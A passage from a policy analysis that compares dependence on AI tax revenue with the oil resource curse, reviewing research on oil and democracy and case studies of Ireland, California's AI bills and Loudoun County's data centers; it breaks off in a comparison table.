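Governments can also use oil money to buy support, by giving jobs, fuel subsidies and contracts to people who might otherwise oppose them. Ross cites studies of Saudi Arabia and Libya, and of Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule. A rich government can also crowd out independent business and civic groups, or spend more on soldiers and police.

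Oil revenue can also weaken the state's ability to administer and regulate, though more slowly. To tax incomes, a government has to find out who earns what, train inspectors, keep records and run courts that settle disputes. An oil state can do without most of this, but officials who have never had to audit companies are poorly prepared to regulate them later. *The Price of Wealth* (1997), by Kiren Chaudhry, describes how Saudi Arabia let its tax administration wither during the oil boom.

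John Waterbury, a specialist whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the theory to AI that can do nearly any job. Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI does the work, schools no longer bring in that extra tax, and the government can live on taxes from AI companies instead.

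Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. By their figures, natural resources bring in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is beginning when other countries' revenue sources start to resemble these.

The United States is far from that point. By the rough calculation from RAND's premises, AI would have to take over about three-fifths of all paid work before developers paid 30 percent of federal revenue, even if they received all the resulting profit.

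The share of a government's revenue that comes from resources is also a weak warning sign on its own. Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo get about the same share, but Norway is among the richest and best-governed countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

The essay also compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, a pair it takes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had one autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help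 people in a world with advanced AI, because a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear one.

They expect the AI version of the curse to be worse for two other reasons. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments cannot function without them. Citizens pay taxes and staff the police, the courts and the civil service, where they can refuse orders. AI could replace people in all of these roles. Elections might continue, but a government that needed its citizens less would lose less by ignoring them or restricting their rights.

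Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy of taxing AI and sharing out the money. People would come to depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. The payments might keep everyone comfortable, but officials would gain power over the people they are supposed to serve. The later stage of Korinek and Lockwood's plan would have the same problem.

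Both works use oil states as an illustration and add no new data on them. Research on oil states can test only their claims about revenue, since every oil state so far has employed people to guard and run it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the other ties between governments and citizens, the oil record could understate the danger.

### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

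Ross tested the theory using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured democracy with a score from 0 to 10, which reflects how a country chooses its leaders and limits their power. He predicted each country's score from facts about it five years earlier, including its score at that time, its income per person, the Muslim share of its population, and its exports of oil and other fuels as a share of GDP.

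Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a country like Angola, whose fuel exports were worth 45 percent of GDP, that is a difference of roughly 1.5 points. Metal and ore exports had a similar effect, but food exports did not, which fits the theory because farming produces little rent.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its income started at $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it started at $8,000. Ross notes that big oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

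Ross also tested whether low taxes explained oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales became more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, leaving most of it to other explanations. The link between taxes and democracy also weakened when he looked two or three years ahead, which suggests that people react to a tax increase quickly or not at all.

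Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This weakens the main result, because comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Sweden in many ways besides its oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) collected data going back to 1800 and examined whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They also ran statistical tests covering 163 countries and found no sign that resource income made countries less democratic.

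In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran those tests with the same data and reached a different conclusion. One of their objections is that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Suppose an oil country's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. The oil country seems to have done well if we look at it alone, but oil may have held it back.

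Andersen and Ross also object that the data cover two centuries, most of which had hardly any oil production. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit, because they had favorable contracts and set the prices at which their own subsidiaries traded with each other. Then governments seized oil fields and rewrote contracts. According to an estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

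Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted as oil states only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time, a test that the 2001 study's finding had failed.

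The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by one point over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in oil producers' scores after 1984. Researchers who have since reanalyzed the data disagree about how robust the post-1980 result is.

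The most useful finding for AI is that oil did little visible harm to democracy while companies kept the profit, and the harm appeared once governments collected it. Several leading AI developers still pay no federal corporate income tax, so governments today are more like an oil state in 1960 than one in 1980. A government that cannot tax AI profits may end up poor but will not become a rentier state.

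### What the government's own accounts show

Most of this research measures how much oil a country produces, although the theory is about how the government is funded. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, therefore assembled better revenue figures for about 155 countries between 1990 and 2010. They separated ordinary taxes from non-tax revenue, which comes mostly from natural resources.

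They found that dictatorships with a lot of non-tax revenue rarely became democracies. The table gives their estimates for a typical developing country without a civil war. The right-hand column extends these estimates by assuming that the yearly chance stays the same.

| Non-tax revenue, percent of GDP | Chance of becoming a democracy within a year, percent | Chance within ten years, percent |
|---|---|---|
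| 2 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 26 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1 |

The figures in the last two rows are imprecise, but the pattern is strong.

The size of the long-run change in a country's democracy score is much less certain. Senegal raised 91 percent of its revenue from ordinary taxes and Nigeria 22 percent. Moving from Senegal's share to Nigeria's would eventually lower a country's score by 80 points out of 100 in one of Prichard and colleagues' models, and by 14 points in another.

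More non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy in nearly every test, but more tax revenue was not reliably associated with more democracy. Non-tax revenue therefore seems to harm democracy more than the absence of taxes does. If that is right, rentier-state theory barely applies to a country that imports its AI and loses wage taxes without gaining other revenue.

The published version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), concludes that resource money works against democracy rather than merely stabilizing whatever government is in power. It also finds that the effect builds up over a long time, and that oil matters more than minerals because governments are better at turning oil into revenue.

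The effect may be reversible. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their oil output peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

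The pattern still has large exceptions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the curse may exist only in certain places and periods.

### Experiments with taxes and windfalls

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) tested whether paying taxes changes how people think about their government, which comparisons between countries cannot show. The experiment involved 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends on natural resources and transfers from the central government. Some participants made a simulated tax payment to the district and learned how much of its budget came from taxes. Others paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls. Paler then asked everyone about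 their views and invited them to join a postcard campaign, which took a little effort and so revealed more than a survey answer would.

The people who had paid the simulated tax were more willing to monitor the government and less willing to support the incumbent, but there was little evidence that they took more part in politics. They seemed to feel that the budget belonged to them. People in the windfall group were less interested in finding out what the government was doing, but no more tolerant of waste once they heard about it. Other researchers have since rerun Paler's analysis with her data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

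The economist Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studies a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large Congolese city where hardly anyone had paid the tax before. The government sent collectors to some of 356 neighborhoods, chosen at random. In those neighborhoods, the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent, and residents were about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely than residents elsewhere to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. The increase in participation was almost half as large as the increase in payment, so some people may have become more active just because the state had asked them for money.

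In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues found that Brazilian towns that received extra federal money had more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. The federal government gives towns more money once their population passes certain thresholds, such as 10,188 inhabitants, so the researchers compared towns just above a threshold with similar towns just below it. They argue that a larger budget makes theft easier to hide, which attracts dishonest politicians to office and makes them harder for voters to recognize. But towns on both sides of a threshold rely on federal money, so the comparison shows the harm from a larger windfall without testing whether taxing citizens makes governments answer to them more.

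Other studies cast doubt on whether the source of the money matters at all. In 2019, Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin and colleagues published *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, whose title states their finding. Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They told some people that the local budget came from taxes and others that it came from mining, while keeping its size the same. They also varied how strongly people felt that the money was theirs. They could create this feeling more easily for taxes than for mining fees, but many people hardly knew which taxes they paid, which weakened that feeling.

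If accountability depends on ownership, a government could perhaps create ownership without a tax. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Replacing income tax with a consumption tax, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, might have the opposite effect, because shoppers notice a tax less when it is part of the price.

A windfall does not always lead to lower taxes, either. After a reform in 1999, some Indonesian districts received money from natural resources while districts across the provincial border did not. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares the two groups before and after the reform. The districts with the extra money spent more but left local taxes unchanged, so residents would have had as much reason as before to hold officials to account.

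These experiments give modest support to the idea that paying taxes makes people watch their government more closely. They cover poor places and short periods, and most of them measure what citizens demand, not whether the government responds. An American who loses a job to AI after paying income tax for 30 years may stay interested in politics. Someone who has never had a job might be less interested, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

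### Norway

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and remained a healthy democracy. The government fund that invests its oil income was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who attributes much of this success to the institutions Norway already had when it found oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had capable officials, little corruption, reliable courts and a press that kept watch on all of them.

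These institutions shaped what the government did with the money. A budget guideline limits annual spending from the fund to the fund's expected real return, currently 3 percent. On $1.7 trillion, that comes to $51 billion, or about $9,000 per person. Norwegians still pay for much of their government through ordinary taxes, so the tax offices kept operating and citizens still had reasons to complain. Norway also had the skill to tax oil companies that might otherwise have understated their prices. It used the norm tax that Irwin and colleagues would copy for tokens.

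Oil generally seems to do less harm in countries with strong institutions. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Prichard and colleagues likewise found that non-tax revenue had no significant effect in existing democracies.

Drago and Laine nevertheless say few countries could follow Norway's example, because few are as well run. That is true worldwide, but the countries most likely to collect large taxes from AI developers have far more in common with Norway in 1970 than with Equatorial Guinea. Venezuela is a better reason for caution, because it became a dictatorship after four decades as a democracy that depended on oil revenue.

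In one of Prichard and colleagues' models, a democracy that raises 90 percent of its revenue from taxes has a 99.3 percent chance of still being a democracy a year later, compared with 92.7 percent for one that raises only 20 percent from taxes. The lower figure is very uncertain, but if it were right, a democracy that stayed at 20 percent would have less than an even chance of lasting ten years.

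### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Governments could raise their share of oil profits so sharply in the 1970s because oil fields cannot be moved. For the same reason, relying on foreign oil companies for revenue did not make governments treat them gently. The companies could withdraw their engineers but not the oil, and some of the governments that relied on them most seized their property.

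AI developers are in a stronger position because they could move their models and patents abroad. A government could seize their data centers, but the chips would be out of date within a few years. Developers could therefore keep their taxes low by threatening to leave. This makes a government less likely to ever live on AI profits as Kuwait lives on oil, and one that did would have more to fear from the companies it taxes than an oil state does.

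The oil research rests on a theory that links taxes to democracy. Prichard and colleagues explain this link as a bargain in which rulers give a voice to people who could otherwise hide their wealth or take it elsewhere. For most of modern history, a large part of the public had that power. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes and could leave, then by the same logic the government would make its concessions to them.

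This prediction cannot be tested with existing data, because no country has yet collected enough corporate tax from AI developers to show whether it affects accountability more like ordinary taxes or more like oil money. In Prichard and colleagues' figures, it would count as ordinary tax revenue, which they expect to make governments more accountable. But it would come from a few companies and would not depend on citizens' work, which makes it look more like oil money.

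Rich democracies have some protection because their tax offices and courts exist before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI may replace many of the people who work in them. Norway's institutions withstood a change in who funded the state, but they were staffed by human judges, inspectors and soldiers.

The democracy scores used in the oil studies reflect whether citizens can choose and remove their leaders. They do not measure how strictly those leaders treat the industry that funds the government, which matters for AI oversight. A dictatorship can be harsh with foreign companies, and a government that listens closely to its voters can be lenient with an industry because the voters want its money. If every citizen received $9,000 a year from taxes on AI, a safety rule that cut the payment by a tenth would cost each of them $900, and a politician who proposed it would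 have to justify the loss. American offshore drilling offers better evidence than the politics of oil states on whether officials who collect an industry's money also enforce its safety rules.

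## Ireland, California and Loudoun County: governments that already rely on a few technology companies

Ireland, California and Loudoun County in Virginia get much of their revenue from technology companies or their employees, and they also make rules for those companies. They already had elected leaders, working courts and competent tax offices when that revenue arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. They therefore offer a closer test than oil states of whether officials regulate an industry less strictly when it funds their government. The test is imperfect because only California has passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Ireland mainly regulates how the companies use personal data, and Loudoun County regulates where they build.

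### How much Ireland relies on three companies

Many American companies book large profits in Ireland, which taxed them at 12.5 percent for two decades and has charged the largest groups 15 percent since 2024. Corporation tax raised about €7 billion in 2016. In 2025 it raised €34.7 billion, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by the Revenue Commissioners, Ireland's tax authority. About €1.8 billion of that was back tax that Apple owed after a court ruling. The other €32.9 billion was a little under a third of the €106 billion in tax receipts listed in the same agency's *Headline Results 2025*.

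Ten companies paid 56 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, down from 57 percent in 2024, RTÉ reports. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's budget watchdog, counts all the subsidiaries of a corporate group as one company and gets 59 percent for 2024, up from 32 percent in 2008. Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly alone paid 46 percent in 2024, or about €13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026).

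If those three paid the same share in 2025, they contributed about €15 billion, or a seventh of all tax. Counting social insurance contributions as tax lowers that fraction to an eighth. Either fraction is around half the share of revenue that Norway gets from natural resources, according to the figures in *The Intelligence Curse*.

Ireland also relies on a drug company for tax revenue. Eli Lilly's Irish tax bill almost tripled to €6.6 billion in 2025, according to The Currency, an amount equal to a fifth of Ireland's corporation tax revenue that year. Eli Lilly, which makes weight-loss drugs, has little reason to care how Ireland regulates AI, and its payments make the treasury somewhat less reliant on Apple and Microsoft.

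### Why Ireland fought against receiving €13 billion

In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion, plus interest, from Apple. EU law forbids governments to give one company a subsidy that its competitors cannot get, and the Commission concluded that Ireland had given Apple such a subsidy through two tax rulings. The rulings let two Apple subsidiaries assign most of their profit to "head offices" that had no employees or premises and paid tax nowhere. In 2011 one of the subsidiaries made a profit of about €16 billion, and Ireland taxed about €50 million of it.

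The back tax equaled almost two years of Irish corporation tax revenue at the time, and the government went to court to avoid collecting it. Michael Noonan, then finance minister, said Ireland had to defend the integrity of its tax system, give businesses certainty about their taxes, and resist EU interference in national tax policy. Ireland and Apple won in a lower court in 2020 but lost the final appeal in September 2024.

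In his second reason, Noonan came close to saying that Ireland wanted to keep its taxpayers. Refusing the money made financial sense if collecting it would have driven companies away, since two companies paid €11 billion in 2024 alone. But governments often defend their own tax rulings, even when the money is too little to affect their budgets. The Netherlands appealed against a similar order to collect roughly €25 million from Starbucks. Ireland probably resisted partly to keep control of its own tax policy.

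### A privacy regulator whose colleagues checked its work

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, for companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. In cases that affect people in several countries, the DPC must send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the DPC does not accept their objections, a board of all the national regulators makes a binding decision on the dispute.

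These disputes make a useful comparison, because regulators with less money at stake judged the same evidence as the DPC.

| Case | What the DPC proposed | The outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020: late report of a data breach | A fine of at most €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021: poor explanation of how it used data | A fine of €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, January 2023: targeted advertising | Accept Meta's legal justification, fine it for poor disclosure | Justification rejected, fines of €390 million |
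| Facebook, May 2023: sending data to the United States | Order Meta to stop, no fine | The order and a fine of €1.2 billion |

In each of these cases, the other regulators pushed the DPC to be stricter. After the advertising case, the DPC sued the board for telling it to open another investigation into Meta, and lost in 2025.

The leniency of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is clearer than the reason for it. The DPC has to defend its decisions in Irish courts, so it has a reason for caution that the regulators who object to those decisions do not. It was also tiny when the technology companies arrived, with a budget under €2 million in 2014. By 2024 its budget had grown more than tenfold, so a shortage of money explains the early delays better than the low fines proposed later. Dependence on foreign companies does not always lead to small fines either. Luxembourg, another small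 country that lives partly on such companies, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

None of the companies in the table is among Ireland's three largest taxpayers. If the DPC had been protecting tax revenue, we would expect it to be most careful with Apple and Microsoft. There is little evidence on whether it was. The DPC fined LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, €310 million in 2024. None of the fines above €100 million that it announced from 2021 to mid-2025 fell on Apple, but Apple earns less from targeted advertising than Meta does, so a privacy regulator has less to object to.

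Fines imposed by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) go to the Irish treasury, which should make the state more willing to impose them. But companies appeal, and Ireland had collected very little of the total by 2025. That year the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the DPC's three commissioners. Critics of the appointment worry about regulatory capture, a concern that does not depend on Meta paying tax in Ireland.

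The DPC has sometimes acted quickly on AI. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' posts at the DPC's request. Two months later the DPC took X to the High Court in Dublin over the training of its Grok model, and X agreed to stop using the European posts it had collected that summer. Meta started training on Europeans' posts in 2025, after making changes that satisfied the DPC.

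### Who regulates AI developers in Ireland

The EU's AI Act gives Ireland much less power over AI developers than EU privacy law does. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google develop. Irish authorities supervise AI products used in Ireland, such as software that sorts job applications. The Irish government has divided this work among 15 existing agencies, with a new national office to coordinate them.

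The officials who can fine a developer over its model therefore work for the AI Office, which does not collect the developer's corporation tax. If a developer threatened to move its profits out of Dublin, the threat would worry the Irish finance minister, who has no control over the AI Office. Ireland could still lobby for weaker rules when EU governments negotiate new laws. If it did, its dependence on developers' taxes would affect how the law is written more than how it is enforced.

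### How easily the companies could leave Ireland

Profit can enter or leave Ireland without any employees moving. Irish GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because a few multinationals, especially Apple, had moved patents and other intangible assets to Irish subsidiaries. A company could sell these assets to a subsidiary in another country, though Ireland would charge an exit tax on the gain.

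So far the departures that officials feared have not happened. When Ireland agreed in 2021 to raise its corporation tax rate to 15 percent for large groups, its finance department expected the wider international tax reform to cost about €2 billion a year. Instead, corporation tax revenue almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, mainly because the top three payers paid more, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council. Tax practitioners writing in Finance Dublin see no sign of a dramatic exit since then, although taxpayer confidentiality would hide a smaller one.

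The 15 percent rate is part of an international agreement, so a company that left Ireland would often pay at least 15 percent elsewhere too. Such agreements weaken the threat to leave because companies gain less by moving. Apple also has thousands of employees in Cork, where it opened a factory in 1980. But a fall in iPhone sales or a change in American tax law could cost the treasury a great deal even if no company closed an office.

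Ireland has set up two funds to prepare for such a loss. The Future Ireland Fund is to receive 0.8 percent of GDP every year until 2035, and a smaller fund for infrastructure and climate projects is to receive €2 billion a year until 2030. The government expected the two funds together to hold about €16 billion by the end of 2025, roughly what the three largest payers contribute in a year. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council wants the government to save more.

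Savings of this kind could also help regulators. With a year's worth of Apple's and Microsoft's taxes in reserve, a finance minister can risk finding out whether a threat to leave is real, but has to take the threat more seriously if the money has already been spent on nurses' pay.

### California taxes the engineers' shares

California depends on technology companies mostly through the income tax their employees pay. Large technology companies pay engineers partly in stock, often as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in installments. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office explains that each installment counts as ordinary income, valued at the share price on the day it arrives. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares at $200 each earns $200,000. If the price halves, the engineer earns $100,000 for the same work, and the state collects less than half the tax because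 its rates rise with income.

California employers withhold part of their employees' stock pay and send the tax to the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) estimates that stock pay at ten large technology companies now brings in about $14 billion a year, or 13 percent of the income tax that employers withhold, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Withholding makes up roughly 70 percent of personal income tax, so these ten companies' stock pay accounts for about 9 percent of the total.

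That 9 percent understates how much the state relies on the technology boom. The richest 1 percent of Californians pay nearly half of its personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025), and much of their income comes from investments. When share prices fell in late 2022, withholding for one quarter was almost $3 billion lower than a year earlier, and stock pay at the big technology companies explained only a small part of the drop.

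California's revenue from engineers' salaries and stock is a tax on pay, so it would be among the revenue at risk in the simulations of a falling labor share. A few AI companies can make a government richer and more dependent on them while it still relies on wage taxes. If AI later replaced the engineers, California would lose this revenue.

### What Anthropic's listing brought in

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 added about $1 billion to California's tax withholding that month. This was about a tenth of the month's total, but less than 1 percent of the more than $100 billion the state withholds in a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the effect to continue because Anthropic will now regularly withhold tax on stock pay. The Office's figure of $14 billion does not yet include Anthropic.

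Facebook's 2012 listing brought the state $1.3 billion, according to Stanciuc's *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (2026), although Facebook was then worth far less than Anthropic is now. The two sums may not cover the same taxes, but Stanciuc gives good reasons why a listing now yields less than its size suggests. Facebook's employees owed tax on years of accumulated stock all at once when the company went public. Many newer companies grant stock that becomes taxable as soon as employees have worked long enough, so the state collects part of the tax before the listing. Companies also organize private sales before they list, which spread the income over several years. Founders can put off the tax by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them.

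### A budget that needs the boom to continue

California Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget, signed in June 2026, relied on revenue from the AI boom to postpone large cuts to health care (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the stock market has reached a dangerous stage. If the market only slows down, the state faces a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and about $15 billion a year later. If it crashes during 2027, the yearly deficit reaches about $35 billion, more than the state's reserves and borrowing could cover.

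Yu reports a warning from California's chief budget analyst that, to close the $15 billion gap, the state would have to cancel essentially every expansion of services since 2019 or introduce a new tax bigger than its current income tax of 10 to 12 percent on top earners. The residents who could lose those services now have a stake in high AI share prices, though few of them own any shares. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, would have to consider those residents when deciding whether to sign a strict AI law.

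A single safety rule would put much less money at risk than a crash. If a rule lowered the share prices of all ten companies by 10 percent, the state would lose about $1.4 billion a year in withholding on their employees' stock pay, or about 1 percent of its income tax revenue. The loss could be larger if investors took the rule as a sign that stricter rules would follow.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53

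In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

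Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would cover harmless uses of large models but miss dangerous uses of small ones. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against holding back innovation, but he did not mention tax revenue.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It has no outside-audit or shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for disasters. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. At its late-2026 revenue, OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. When it announced the law, the governor's office again praised the state's AI companies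 and the jobs they create.

Revenue does not explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other, since the state was at least as dependent on technology stock pay in 2025 as in 2024. The obvious difference is that SB 53 required much less. It also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Dependence could still have limited how much any bill could require, and Lindblom's theory predicts this kind of unspoken limit.

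Political pressures unrelated to California's income tax explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047 about as well as the state's reliance on that tax does. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Some researchers thought it would harm people who build on open-weight models. Newsom was also widely expected to run for president, and would need donors and a reputation for being good for business.

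OpenAI warned in a letter to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. A developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply, unless it also gave up its customers in California, the most populous American state.

### When politicians openly fear losing taxpayers

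Newsom spoke much more openly about departures when the subject was a tax. A health care union put a measure on California's November 2026 ballot that would impose a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. Newsom and several large technology companies opposed it, and TIME (2026) reports that opponents expected billionaires to leave the state. Newsom promised to stop the tax to "protect" the technology industry, according to Fortune (2026).

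Six of California's 214 billionaires, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved away before the cutoff date of January 1, 2026. They would have paid $27 billion of the $100 billion the tax was supposed to raise.

Economists disagree about what such departures cost the state in the long run. A study described in a later Fortune article (2026) calculates that if every billionaire left at once, it would take 25 years for the lost income tax to add up to $100 billion. That implies a loss of $4 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the state's income tax. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* estimates that the state would be $25 billion worse off, because it would lose the income tax permanently but collect the wealth tax only once. It adds that the state could also lose taxes from the billionaires' businesses.

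Page and Brin could leave California without taking Google's engineers with them, so the state still collects tax on the engineers' stock. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept a large engineering staff in California.

The fight over the wealth tax is weak evidence that fear of losing taxpayers did not decide the 2024 veto. Californian politicians are willing to say that a policy will drive away taxpayers, so Newsom would probably have mentioned that fear if it had been decisive. The evidence is weak because rejecting a tax for fear of losing revenue sounds more respectable than rejecting a safety rule for the same reason.

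### Loudoun County lives on servers

Loudoun County, near Washington, has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. They occupy less than 3 percent of the county's land and generate 38 percent of its general fund revenue, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the head of the county's economic development office. That 38 percent is a larger share of revenue than Ireland gets from all corporation tax.

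Most of the money comes from a tax on the computers inside the buildings. The *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, lists tax rates of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value for data-center equipment and $0.805 for land and buildings. At these rates, equipment assessed at $1 billion brings in $41.5 million a year, as much as about 6,400 houses assessed at $800,000 each.

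Loudoun County's residents benefit directly from data center revenue. The county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, credited the growth in that revenue when he proposed the largest cut in tax rates in at least a decade for the 2026 budget, Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports. The county has also hired more people, whose salaries would be hard to cut if the revenue stopped growing. Its departments' spending grew by about 10 percent a year between 2023 and 2027, and the 2027 budget added 234 positions.

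The Loudoun Coalition warns of "extreme imbalances" in the tax base, because data centers make up 71 percent of all business property. County officials have worried about this for years. Servers lose taxable value as they age, so revenue falls unless companies keep replacing them. The county once overestimated its revenue because electricity grid problems had delayed upgrades, then underestimated it the next year. According to Data Center Dynamics, its budget managers then considered setting aside more than $70 million for bad years. Data centers now bring the county roughly $1 billion a year, so that reserve would replace less than a month of their taxes.

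### Ending automatic approval

For years a company could build a data center in many parts of Loudoun "by right", meaning that the county had to approve any plan that met its zoning and building rules. In March 2025 the elected Board of Supervisors ended this. Each new data center now needs a special exception, which the board votes on after a public hearing. The board let some projects already under way continue under the old rules.

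Loudoun is the most dependent of the three governments, yet it tightened its rules for the industry that funds so much of its budget. The most likely reason is that voters live next to the data centers. They complained about noise from cooling equipment, large buildings near their homes and new power lines. Californians can't directly observe an AI developer skipping a safety test, so voters may push back less against weak oversight of AI models than against badly placed data centers.

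The new rule also put little existing revenue at risk, because the data centers already there kept their permits and continued to pay taxes. The county risked future growth, but suitable land was running out anyway. Existing owners may have gained, since a limit on new sites makes the old ones more valuable. Stigler argued that established companies often want this kind of limit, so the decision is weaker evidence of the county's independence from the industry than it seems. The board can still approve as many data centers as it likes, and can now ask for something in return.

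A data center is hard to move. The Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative* attributes the industry's growth in the area partly to the nearby federal government, open land and recycled water for cooling. Companies also want to be near the fiber-optic cables and other data centers already there. But the servers, which account for most of the tax, wear out or become obsolete within several years. An unhappy owner could keep the building and install its newest servers in another state, which would gradually reduce the county's revenue.

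### What a company gains by leaving

A company's threat to leave is strongest when leaving would both deprive the government of revenue and free the company from the rule. The three governments differ in both respects.

| Government | What produces the revenue | How quickly it could go | Would leaving escape the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Profits from patents and other intangible assets | Within months, on paper | Partly: the same EU privacy law applies, but another country's regulator would lead |
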